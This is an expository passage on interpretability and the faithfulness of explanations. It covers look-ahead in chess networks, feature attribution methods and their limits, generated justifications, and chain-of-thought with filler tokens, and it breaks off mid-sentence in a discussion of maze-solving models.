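Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether a network without a search plays by recognition alone. They studied Leela's policy network, which has 15 layers. At each layer, the network keeps a separate set of activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, for every square of the board. The researchers therefore knew where to look for information about a future move.

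One study of Leela's chess network used 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version didn't. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network chooses the sacrifice because of the checkmate, it should represent something about h4 before any piece has moved.

The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads information from activations. Given the square of the first move, the probe predicted where the player's next move would land (h4 in the example). It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. This shows that the trained network contains the information, but not that the information affects its choice.

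To test the effect, they also ran the network on a slightly altered board, for example with one piece added or removed, where a different move was best. They then copied the activations for a single square from that run into the run on the original board. Copying the tenth-layer activations for the square of the follow-up move reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the square of the first move, the most influential other square in each puzzle had an average effect of 0.55, which would lower 50% to about 37%.

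They also found that one component of the network often carries the information from the square of the follow-up move to the square of the first move. Setting the number that controls this connection to zero reduced the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the component's other 4,095 connections to zero together had a much smaller effect.

These interventions are good evidence that later moves influence the first one, at least in the positions tested. The puzzles were unusually tactical. In 83% of them, the opponent captured on the square of the first move, as in the knight sacrifice, and the effects were weaker in the rest. The researchers also followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they couldn't tell whether the network compared alternatives.

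Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work to the player's third and fourth moves, counting the move about to be played as the first. Information about the fourth move was weak but detectable. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two first moves that were about equally good. Disrupting the square of a later move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line, as we would expect if it compared the two lines.

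Cruz concedes he can't tell whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. One component responded to lines in which the player moves to a square, the opponent captures there, and the player then moves elsewhere, whether this sequence came early or late in the line. That could be a general method of looking ahead, or a learned pattern that applies to imagined positions as well as the real one.

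A network that is run only once can still do more than match the current board against stored examples. One pass through Leela's network consists of 15 layers in sequence, and later layers can use what earlier ones have computed. Chang and colleagues define pattern matching by how far a network's correct answers extend beyond its training data, not by how many times the program runs the network. To find out whether Leela's look-ahead is pattern matching in that sense, researchers would have to test it on positions outside that range. Language models may also deliberate through the steps they write, which a chess network that outputs only moves can't do.

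### A solution that does not decide the move

A line of play that can be read from a network's activations may not be the reason for its move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined which move Leela's policy network would choose after each layer if the remaining layers contributed nothing. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer, but the final layers replaced it with a worse one. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles".

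The look-ahead worked in these puzzles too. Probes could identify the follow-up move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that the network solved, and the interventions of Jenner and colleagues had similar but somewhat smaller effects. Most of the correct solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases the network chose a quiet move instead. The value output of Leela's network rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the chosen one in 97% of the forgotten puzzles, so it could be used to justify a move that the network's other output had not chosen.

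Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network forgets solutions because it has learned to prefer safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in puzzles that call for a sacrifice. When they altered its activations so that it gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it. On a general set of puzzles, the altered network also solved 34.4% of those that the original hadn't solved at *any* layer, so bolder play may help with puzzles whether or not the network had already found the answer.

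A long enough tree search also recovers the forgotten moves, much as the search in the small example overturned the policy network's preference. But anyone who read the winning line from the network's activations and gave it as the reason for the move would be wrong in these cases, because the network represented that line but chose a different move.

### Human concepts and new ones

Besides citing lines of moves, chess players give reasons such as king safety, weak pawns and control of the centre. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), Thomas McGrath and colleagues looked for human concepts like these in AlphaZero's activations. They used linear probes, which estimate a concept, such as how safe the king is, from a weighted sum of the activations. They found that the network encodes many concepts resembling those of human players, although it was trained without human games.

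If a probe can recover king safety from AlphaZero's network, then the network contains information about king safety, but it may not have used that information to choose a particular move. Probes for existing concepts also can't find concepts that people don't have yet.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that are missing from human play. They represented a concept as a direction in the network's activations, so that a position can have more or less of it. They used both the network and its search tree to look for directions associated with a planned sequence of moves, and favoured those that involve few activations. They kept a concept only if it helped another AI system that hadn't already learned it to solve a task, and if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones.

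The researchers turned the remaining concepts into puzzles for four top grandmasters. The grandmasters tried to find the best moves, then studied AlphaZero's moves in example positions, and were tested again. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often afterwards. In one example, most players would continue an attack by capturing with the rook, but AlphaZero retreats its queen so it can regroup its pieces on the other side of the board.

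With only four participants, the size of the improvement isn't very informative. The teaching method matters more to whether networks can give their reasons. Much like radiologists, the grandmasters learned from examples rather than a stated principle, and they described AlphaZero's plans in their own words. A grandmaster's description may be a good reason for the queen's retreat without being what led AlphaZero to play it. Schut and colleagues note that it's hard to establish a causal link between a concept and a network's output.

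### Generated commentary

The strongest chess engines don't produce sentences, and systems that do are much weaker at chess. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela in April 2026, and reports that no known language model had reached competition level by reasoning in words. Developers of automatic commentary have therefore combined a chess engine with a separate system that writes text.

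Researchers have connected chess engines to text generators in different ways. *Automated Chess Commentator Powered by Neural Chess Engine* (2019) trained the engine and the generator together, so that the generator could use the engine's internal representations and predicted moves. *Improving Chess Commentaries by Combining Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning Engines* (2022) used tags derived from the chess engine Leela to control what kind of comment the language model wrote. *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (2024) extracts concepts from an expert chess model, selects the important ones and gives them to a language model to express. Its developers report comments as good as human ones or better.

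Some comments depend on the engine more closely than others, because they make different kinds of claims. One sample comment in the 2022 paper calls a move "An inaccuracy for white as it leaves the rook hanging". The engine's evaluation can confirm that the move was inaccurate, and anyone can see on the board whether the rook is undefended. Another sample explains a move as "Trying to force a queen's trade". That describes the player's aim, which the engine's evaluation of the move doesn't reveal.

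A comment explaining a move that an engine chose is a claim about the engine. As Jacovi and Goldberg argued, good ratings from readers don't show that such a claim is true. Giving the text generator the engine's evaluation makes gross errors less likely, but the generator can still add a familiar human motive that played no part in the engine's choice. If the comment gives a queen trade as the reason for the move, a better test than reader ratings would be to alter the position so that the trade is impossible and see whether the engine still plays the move. If it does, the trade probably wasn't needed to produce the choice.

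## Explanations added after a network has chosen

A comment on a chess engine's move is a reason that another system adds after the engine has chosen. Researchers add reasons to a deep network's choices in two general ways. One is feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by its contribution to the output. The other is to train a network to write the kind of sentence a person would give as a reason.

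### Gradients and Shapley values

The simplest score is the gradient, which measures how fast the output would change if one input changed very slightly and the others stayed the same:

$$g_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

Here $f$ is the network's output, such as its score for "dog", and $x_i$ is one input, such as the brightness of a pixel. For a linear model $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradients are the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. In a deep network the gradients differ from one image to the next, and software usually displays them as a heatmap.

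Gradients describe only the effects of tiny changes in the input. The unit that decides about the cheese festival outputs 1 or 0, so a slight change in the weather almost never alters its decision. Its gradient is therefore zero even when the weather was decisive. A deep network has a similar problem when its output has levelled off. Integrated Gradients, a popular remedy, compares the input with a baseline such as a black image. It averages the gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the difference between the input and the baseline.

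The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides joint winnings among players. In feature attribution the players are the inputs, and the score of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

$N$ is the set of all inputs, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when the inputs outside $S$ are replaced with baseline values. The formula averages how much adding input $i$ changes the output, over every possible order of adding the inputs one at a time.

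Suppose a model scores a patient's risk of pneumonia with the formula $f = a + 2b + 4ab$, where $a$ is 1 if the patient has a fever, $b$ is 1 if the patient has a cough, and each is 0 otherwise. The last term is an interaction, which adds 4 points only if the patient has both symptoms. Such a patient scores 7, and the baseline is a patient with neither symptom.

| Order | Fever adds | Cough adds |
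|---|---|---|
| Fever first | 1 | 6 |
| Cough first | 5 | 2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 3 | 4 |

The two Shapley values add up to 7, because the calculation splits the interaction equally. But if the patient's fever went away, the output would fall by 5, not by fever's Shapley value of 3. The gradients, 5 for fever and 6 for cough, give the correct changes in this case. The model $f = 3a + 4b$, in which the symptoms don't interact, would give this patient the same Shapley values.

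The scores also depend on the baseline. If we compare the patient with a population in which half the people have a fever and, independently, half have a cough, the scores drop to 2 for fever and 2.5 for cough.

A Shapley value of 3 for fever means that fever accounts for 3 of the model's 7 points under this rule and baseline. The score doesn't justify the diagnosis, because it doesn't explain why fever supports that diagnosis. A doctor would add that fever and a cough together suggest a lung infection, whereas the scores don't even show that the combination mattered. A hospital's stamp on an X-ray could also correctly be given a score of 3, although the stamp is no reason to diagnose anything.

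With 20 inputs there are more than two quintillion orders, so SHAP, the best-known software for this purpose, approximates the values. In the theory behind SHAP, $v(S)$ is the output we would expect if we knew only the inputs in $S$. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a small example where this definition goes wrong. The model has two inputs, each 0 or 1. If $x_1 = 1$, the output is 1 whatever $x_2$ is. If $x_1 = 0$, the output is −0.5 for $x_2 = 0$ and 1.5 for $x_2 = 1$. We want to explain the output when both inputs are 1.

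If all four combinations are equally likely, the expected output is 0.75 when we know neither input, 1 when we know $x_1$, 1.25 when we know $x_2$, and 1 when we know both. Learning $x_1$ adds 0.25 if we learn it first and subtracts 0.25 if we learn it second, so its score is 0. Learning $x_2$ adds 0.5 if we learn it first and nothing if we learn it second, so its score is 0.25. But $x_1$ alone guarantees the output, so changing $x_2$ would make no difference.

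Létoffé and colleagues propose setting $v(S)$ to 1 if the inputs in $S$ guarantee the output and to 0 otherwise, which gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0. They are promoting their own tool, and SHAP's scores are correct as measures of expectations. Still, SHAP's scores would mislead a loan applicant who wants to know what to change. When the researchers compared the two tools' rankings of the most important inputs, the average overlap (on a scale from 0 to 1) ranged from 0 for a deep network that reads handwritten digits to 0.84 for a decision tree. They conclude that the tools' results are essentially uncorrelated, which seems too strong for the simplest models.

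### Heatmaps of networks that have learned nothing

A heatmap that highlights the bird in a photograph can look convincing even if it doesn't depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the maps before and after. A network with random weights can't recognise birds, so a method that still produces the same map isn't explaining how the trained network recognises them.

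Plain gradients passed this test, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network rather than at the pixels. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while calculating the gradient, produced nearly the same maps no matter how many layers the researchers randomised. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training.

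After randomisation, the positive and negative scores from Integrated Gradients no longer matched the original ones, but a viewer could still make out the bird. The same happened when the researchers multiplied each gradient by the pixel's value. The product is zero wherever the pixel is zero, so a handwritten digit on a black background keeps its shape in the map for almost any network.

In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images whose labels they had shuffled. These networks memorised over 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit in an image. Someone looking at a map of these scores could easily believe the network had recognised the digit by its shape.

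Passing the tests shows only that a method responds to the network's weights, and its scores could still be wrong. Researchers sometimes conclude more than this. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that a new image classifier's heatmaps change a lot after randomisation, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model really sees.

### Clever Hans classifiers

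Heatmaps can nevertheless help researchers find mistakes they would otherwise miss. Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was reacting to the body language of the people around him. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, looked for image classifiers that were right for similarly bad reasons. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the network's output backwards through the layers until every pixel has a share.

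One classifier recognised horses very well, but its heatmaps highlighted the bottom left corner of the picture. About a fifth of the horse photographs in the dataset had a source tag there, which nobody had noticed. When the researchers cut the tag out, the classifier became much less confident that the picture showed a horse. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, its answer changed from "car" to "horse".

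This classifier was an older type, not a deep network. A deep network for the same photographs relied on the horse and rider, and cutting out the tag made almost no difference to it. But it had also learned to use padding as a sign of an aeroplane. The network accepted only square images, so the software padded the edges of the others, and in pictures of aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers missed the network's use of padding when they inspected heatmaps by eye, and found it only after a program had grouped the heatmaps by similarity.

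"Because there is a tag in the corner" faithfully explains the first classifier's choice but does nothing to justify it. The edited photographs confirmed that the tag caused the choice. The heatmap alone would have been weaker evidence, since Adebayo and colleagues note that on some networks one version of relevance propagation gives the same scores as multiplying gradients by pixel values, the method whose maps kept their outlines after randomisation.

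*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) reports that such shortcuts are also widespread in models that learn from unlabelled data. Developers use these models as a foundation for many other systems.

### What attribution scores cannot establish

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit for methods that are complete and linear, two properties that many people consider desirable. A method is complete, in their sense, if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output at the baseline. It is linear if, in a model that adds up separate functions of each input, every input gets the score it would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

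The problem appears even in a model with a single input, such as income. Suppose the output is 0 at the baseline income of 0, and 1 at the applicant's income of 1. By completeness, the score for income must then be 1, however the output changes in between. If the output rises steadily from 0 to 1, more income would help the applicant, but if it climbs to 1.5 at half that income and then falls to 1, more income would hurt.

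The theorem generalises this to models with many inputs. It assumes that the input can vary continuously around its present value, and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. It also assumes that the possible models are varied enough to combine any behaviour inside this neighbourhood with simple, piecewise linear behaviour outside it, as networks of reasonable size can. Suppose a user wants to decide between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near the input, such as "more income helps" and "more income hurts", from the scores alone. Then

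$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

where specificity is the chance of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the second is true, each for the least favourable model. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no rule based on the scores is guaranteed to do better than guessing. The proof constructs two models that behave in opposite ways near the input but have the same score, by adjusting how they behave further away.

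This is a worst-case result, and the methods might do better on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and tried to infer from the scores whether raising an input would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost all cases. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method performed close to guessing on images. The image results matter less than they seem to, because the test treated each pixel as a separate input and people rarely want to know about a single pixel.

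The theorem does not cover every case. All these methods recover a linear model's behaviour exactly, and gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes. A user who knows enough about the model to rule out the awkward cases can also do better than guessing. Another option is to skip the scores and run the model many times on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to determine whether a model responds to a 5% change in ten pixels of a watermark, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, provided that the model's output can't change too abruptly.

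### Attribution in 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly accepts that the scores depend on the user's choices. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and want researchers to publish the baseline and other settings with the heatmap. They cite an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also describe Bilodeau's theorem as showing that no method can have a small set of reasonable properties at once. This isn't quite right, since SHAP has both of the properties in question. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) describes the theorem more accurately, as showing that under very general assumptions we can't conclude from a large positive score that the input was important.

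Correlated inputs are a further problem. If a bank's data contain both salary and tax paid, one network may rely on salary and another, equally accurate, on tax paid. In a preprint, *The Attribution Impossibility*, independent researchers Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) claim that no ranking of such inputs by importance can be faithful and stable while also meeting a third condition.

Researchers have also become more careful about the tests. Many used to fault a method if its scores changed when the image changed slightly. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) object that such tests largely ignore whether the network's output changed too. If it did, a good explanation *should* change, and the instability comes from the network. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts scores as faithful only if they predict the effects of interventions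 and the model's training has prepared it for the altered inputs. Without that training, a network might react to a grey patch because it has never seen one, not because of what the patch covers.

In text, one can keep only the high-scoring sentences and check whether the model produces the same output, or remove them and check whether the output gets worse. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) applies both tests to language models and finds that removal has a limited effect, because the models can supply the missing information from what they learned in training. A sentence that contributed to the output may therefore look unimportant in the removal test.

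Some researchers now score the features inside a language model instead of its inputs. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares the SHAP scores of 116 such features with how the output changed when researchers altered each feature's strength. The scores correlated modestly with the size of the effects (0.256) and practically not at all with the direction in which the features pushed the output (−0.054). The weights of a simple linear probe predicted direction better, with a correlation of 0.410.

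### Which propositions a neuron supports

Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, try to explain networks using something more like reasons than numbers. They treat each unit (neuron) in the network as a reason for or against propositions such as "the image shows a 3". To compute a neuron's "reasons vector", they run the network on a sample of labelled inputs and list the neuron's activation for each one.

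They then treat the activations as evidence about which input is the actual one. Every input starts with some probability, usually the same for all. The method multiplies the probability of input $k$ by $e^{x_k}$, where $x_k$ is the neuron's activation on it, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The strength with which the neuron supports a proposition $A$ is

$$\frac{1}{2}\log\frac{\text{odds of }A\text{ afterwards}}{\text{odds of }A\text{ before}}.$$

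Suppose two of four images show a 3, and a neuron has an activation of 2 on those two and 0 on the others. The odds of a 3 rise from 1 to $e^2$, or about 7.4, so the neuron supports the proposition "the image shows a 3" with strength 1. A negative strength would mean that the neuron counts against the proposition. One neuron can support several propositions to different degrees, which suits deep networks, where a neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

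These strengths come from correlations between activations and labels, so Hornischer and Leitgeb also intervened on the network. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, they took the 20 neurons in one layer that counted most strongly against the correct digit and reversed their influence. The network then chose a different digit every time, except for images of a 1. This isn't very surprising, since large changes to 20 neurons could change many predictions. Making the network choose a particular digit by changing the neurons that most strongly supported it was harder, and worked about 60% of the time for most digits. In a small language model that classified film reviews, changing ten neurons reversed about 98% of the classifications that had been correct.

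Hornischer and Leitgeb also trained a digit-recognition network to have stronger reasons for the correct labels. On images deliberately distorted to cause errors, it got 78.6% right at one level of distortion, compared with 69.9% for a network with ordinary training. They acknowledge that they tested many applications briefly rather than a few in depth, and that they leave larger models and harder tasks to future work.

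The method defines precisely what it means for part of a network to support a conclusion, and the interventions show that these parts affect the output. However, the researchers choose the propositions. If nobody thinks to test "there is a tag in the corner", the method won't identify a neuron that supports it. The proposition "the image shows a 3" is also the conclusion itself, whereas a person giving a reason would mention the two open curves.

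### Sentences learned from people

Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, built a system that names a bird's species and adds a sentence justifying its answer. For a western grebe, the sentence might mention its long white neck, pointed yellow beak and red eye. They distinguished such justifications from "introspection" explanations, which describe how the network reached its output, and chose justifications because they are more useful to non-experts.

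A network that had already learned to classify birds supplied the image features and the predicted species. A second network learned to write from about 59,000 sentences, five for each of 11,788 photographs. Its training pursued two goals at once, which we can combine in a quantity to minimise:

$$-\log p(\text{human sentence} \mid I, C) \;-\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[p(C \mid \text{generated sentence})\bigr],$$

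where $I$ is the image, $C$ is the species and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The left-hand term rewards the network for predicting each word of the human sentence. For the other term, the network writes a sentence of its own, and a separate classifier guesses the species from the sentence alone. The better the guess, the higher the reward. "A white bird with grey wings" earns little because it fits many species, while a red eye helps to tell the grebe from an albatross.

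Neither term depends on what the bird classifier used to make its choice. The people who wrote the training sentences were only describing the birds, not explaining a classification. The writing network is also given the predicted species, so it can mention a red eye because western grebes usually have one. A follow-up, *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018), uses another network to check whether the features in the sentence are visible in the picture. This can catch a mention of a red eye that isn't in the picture, but it can't show whether a visible red eye played any part in the classification.

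For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) collected human explanations for a dataset of 570,000 sentence pairs. The first sentence in a pair may entail the second, contradict it or do neither ("neutral"). Crowd workers saw the correct label and explained why it applied. One pair, labelled "contradiction", describes an adult holding a stick and an adult walking away empty-handed. The explanation was that somebody who holds a stick is using their hands. Even with checks on the workers' answers, almost 10% of the explanations were wrong.

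Camburu and colleagues first trained a network to choose a label and then write an explanation for it. This hardly affected its accuracy, which was 83.96% compared with 84.01% without explanations. But they judged only about 35% of its explanations for 80 correctly labelled pairs to be correct.

They also reversed the order, so that one network wrote an explanation and another chose the label from the explanation alone. The share of correct explanations rose to 64% in the best version, while label accuracy fell to about 82%. In this setup the text influences the answer, as it may when a language model writes out its steps first, but the influence need not come from the reasoning in the text. The first network could in effect choose a label and convey it through its wording. A classifier that saw only the human explanations chose the right label 96.83% of the time, partly because explanations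 for neutral pairs tend to contain phrases like "does not imply".

Training on human explanations rewards plausibility because the target sentence is the same however the network reached its answer. The word "sleeping", for example, appears mostly in the second sentences of contradictory pairs. A network that sees only the second sentence gets about 67% of the labels right by using such cues. If a network chooses "contradiction" because of that word, a faithful explanation would give the word as the reason. But no crowd worker would write that, so training would penalise that explanation and reward a sentence about how nobody can sleep and play football at the same time.

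Camburu and colleagues argue that explanations are harder to fake than labels. When they trained a network to write explanations from the second sentence alone, only about 7 in 100 were correct, although a similar network got 66 of the same 100 labels right. This suggests that a correct explanation requires information from both sentences, but it doesn't show that the network used this information when it chose the label. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) notes that researchers typically compare 50 to 100 generated explanations with human ones by hand, because automatic scoring isn't reliable.

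### Predicting the choice from the explanation

Simulatability is a measure that compares explanations with the model's behaviour instead of with human sentences. An observer, either a person or another model, tries to predict the model's output $\hat{y}$ from the input $x$, with and without the explanation $e$:

$$\text{simulatability} = \text{accuracy}(\hat{y} \mid x, e) - \text{accuracy}(\hat{y} \mid x).$$

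The observer has to predict the model's answer, even if that answer is wrong. Developers can also train models to write explanations that score well on this measure.

The main problem is leakage, where the explanation gives away the answer. An explanation such as "I chose neutral because the pair is neutral" would let any observer predict the output perfectly without learning anything about how the model chose it. Suppose an observer correctly predicts 60 of 100 answers from the inputs alone and 90 with the explanations, so that simulatability is 0.30. Suppose also that 80 of the explanations reveal the answer to somebody who hasn't seen the input.

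| Explanations | Correct without them | Correct with them | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 that give away the answer | 48 (60%) | 78 (97.5%) | 0.375 |
| 20 that don't | 12 (60%) | 12 (60%) | 0 |
| All 100 | 60 (60%) | 90 (90%) | 0.30 |

The whole gain comes from explanations that reveal the answer. Averaging the gains of the two groups keeps the many leaking explanations from dominating the result. This gives about 0.19, which still seems generous. A stricter approach is to have the observer predict the model's answer to a different input, since knowing the original answer then helps much less. The bird system's reward, by contrast, encourages leaking, because it is highest when the sentence alone identifies the species. That makes sense for a justification, but the sentence's success at identifying the species is then no evidence of faithfulness.

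Contradictions between a network's explanations can reveal a problem without a human reference sentence. Suppose a network labels one pair "entailment" because a man who leans over a truck is touching it, and another "neutral" because leaning over a truck doesn't imply touching it. At least one of these reasons is bad, and the network may well have written each to suit a label it had chosen on other grounds. *Make Up Your Mind!* (Camburu et al., 2020) searched for inputs that would make an e-SNLI network contradict its own explanations, and found some. Such a contradiction doesn't prove that the explanations are unfaithful, because a network could actually apply different rules to similar cases. Consistent explanations aren't proof of faithfulness either, since a network could repeat the same stock reasons every time without using them to choose.

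Networks can clearly learn to write justifications much like those people give, and some of these justifications are correct. But even a correct justification may not describe how the network made its choice. It can omit something that influenced the answer, or claim an influence that didn't exist. *Did the Model Use That?*, a 2026 paper on language models, counts these two errors separately. To find out whether the red eye mattered to the bird classifier, a researcher would have to recolour the eye in the photograph and see whether the classifier still answers "western grebe".

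## When a model's written steps carry its computation

A chain of thought comes before the answer, unlike the sentence about the grebe's red eye, and each step becomes input for what the model writes next. The steps can therefore be part of the computation that produces the answer. Whether they are depends on the task and the model, and even a chain that contributes to the answer may describe the computation poorly.

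### Why writing helps

Suppose a model has to find the parity of a string of bits, meaning whether the string contains an odd or even number of 1s. It can go from left to right and, after each bit, write 1 if the count of 1s so far is odd and 0 if it is even.

| Bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity so far | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last entry is 1, so the number of 1s is odd. Each entry depends only on the new bit and the entry before it, so the model does one small calculation per token, however long the string is. A running total of payments works the same way.

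A model that answers immediately has to do all its computation in one pass through its layers. Each layer can use only the results of earlier layers, and the number of layers stays the same however long the question is. A 60-layer network that used one layer for each bit of input would run out of layers after 60 bits. If the network writes down an intermediate result, that result goes back in at the first layer, and all 60 layers are available for the next step.

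Parity has a shortcut because a layer can take in all the bits at once, so a network could in principle add up the 1s in parallel and check whether the total is odd. Shortcuts are harder to find when the order of events matters. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups and a model is given a long list of swaps. Each swap's effect on the ball depends on where the ball already is, so counting the swaps doesn't help. But if the model writes down the ball's position after every swap, each step is again trivial.

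### How much the number of steps matters

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what transformers gain from writing before they answer. Let $t(n)$ be the number of intermediate tokens for an input of $n$ tokens, and let $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ be the yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve with that many. Then

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n)+\log n).$$

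$\mathsf{TIME}$ and $\mathsf{SPACE}$ contain the problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve within a given amount of time or memory, ignoring constant factors. Merrill and Sabharwal prove the first part by constructing a transformer that carries out one step of the machine for every token it writes.

| Intermediate tokens | Rough number for an input of 1,000 tokens | What transformers can solve |
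|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in the class TC⁰, which split into parallel calculations with a fixed number of rounds |
| Logarithmic | 10 | Possibly slightly more, but nobody has identified a concrete problem where so few tokens help |
| Linear | 1,000 | Also every problem that requires remembering one of a fixed number of states while reading the input, such as the five cups |
| Polynomial | 1,000,000, if the number is $n^2$ | With high enough powers of $n$, exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

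The positive results depend on some assumptions about the transformer. Each attention component, which collects information from earlier tokens, gives equal weight to every token it uses and no weight to the others. A token can't attend to itself, and the network rescales its activations in a slightly more flexible way than usual. The precision of its numbers is allowed to grow with the logarithm of the total length. The claim that no transformer can solve the cup problem without intermediate tokens also depends on the unproven but widely accepted conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than a class called NC¹.

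The theorem concerns inputs of any length, so a real model may well follow 20 swaps without writing anything. It also shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Still, given the theorem, if a model reliably solves very long serial problems, its intermediate tokens are probably carrying intermediate results, though not necessarily in a form that a person could read.

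### Dots in place of words

Extra tokens can help even if they have no meaning. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, demonstrated this with a problem called 3SUM. Given a list of number pairs, the model has to decide whether any three of them add up to zero in both positions, keeping only the last digit of each sum. In the list

A = 01, B = 10, C = 73, D = 27,

the answer is yes, because B, C and D add up to 10 in each position. A written solution lists the sum of every two entries (11, 74, 28, 83, 37 and 90) and checks whether a third entry cancels one of them. B and C give 83, which 27 cancels.

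Pfau and colleagues trained a small four-layer transformer on a mixture of such written solutions and examples with dots in place of the sums. With dots, it reached 100% accuracy. Models that had to answer immediately did badly, even after five times as many training steps. The dots give the network more positions where it can calculate. It can add one pair at each dot, look for a matching third entry in the next layer, and collect the results at the final token.

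The dots work because the sums don't depend on each other. A row of dots looks the same whether the parity so far is odd or even, so dots can't carry a result to the next step as a written token can. Pfau and colleagues point out that even a polynomial number of filler tokens leaves a transformer within TC⁰. The small model was also hard to train. It learned to use the dots only from written solutions whose steps could run in parallel, not from solutions in which each step depended on the previous result.

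In 2023 and 2024, commercial models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler on common benchmarks, but some newer models benefit from it. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) studied two large models with public weights, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, neither specially trained on filler. On questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 54% to 72%. On small systems of equations, it raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi's from 18% to 36%. Dots, numbers and the alphabet worked about equally well, scrambled sequences worked less well, and filler placed before the question didn't help.

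Brauer and colleagues translated the activations at the dots into tokens. When DeepSeek had to add two facts, the first fact appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both facts were there but the sum was missing. They also copied the activations at the dots from one system of equations into a run on another. This changed the answer in 34.7% of cases, so the activations at the dots affected the answer. But only 6.4% of runs switched to the other system's answer, so most of the changes came from disrupting the computation.

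When the model wrote out its steps, each intermediate value appeared in the activations just before the model wrote it down. With dots instead of steps, the pattern of values looked more like an ordinary single pass spread over several positions. On these equations, at least, the written steps seem to mark roughly when the model computed each value.

### Learning from the wrong steps

If the content of the steps helps a model, training it on irrelevant steps should ruin its performance. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, tested this with mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with a solution and a trace of how A\*, a standard search algorithm, had found it. The trace lists every cell the algorithm considers and every cell it finishes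 with, so a program can check each line. For a second set of models, the researchers shuffled the traces so that each maze came with the trace for a different maze.

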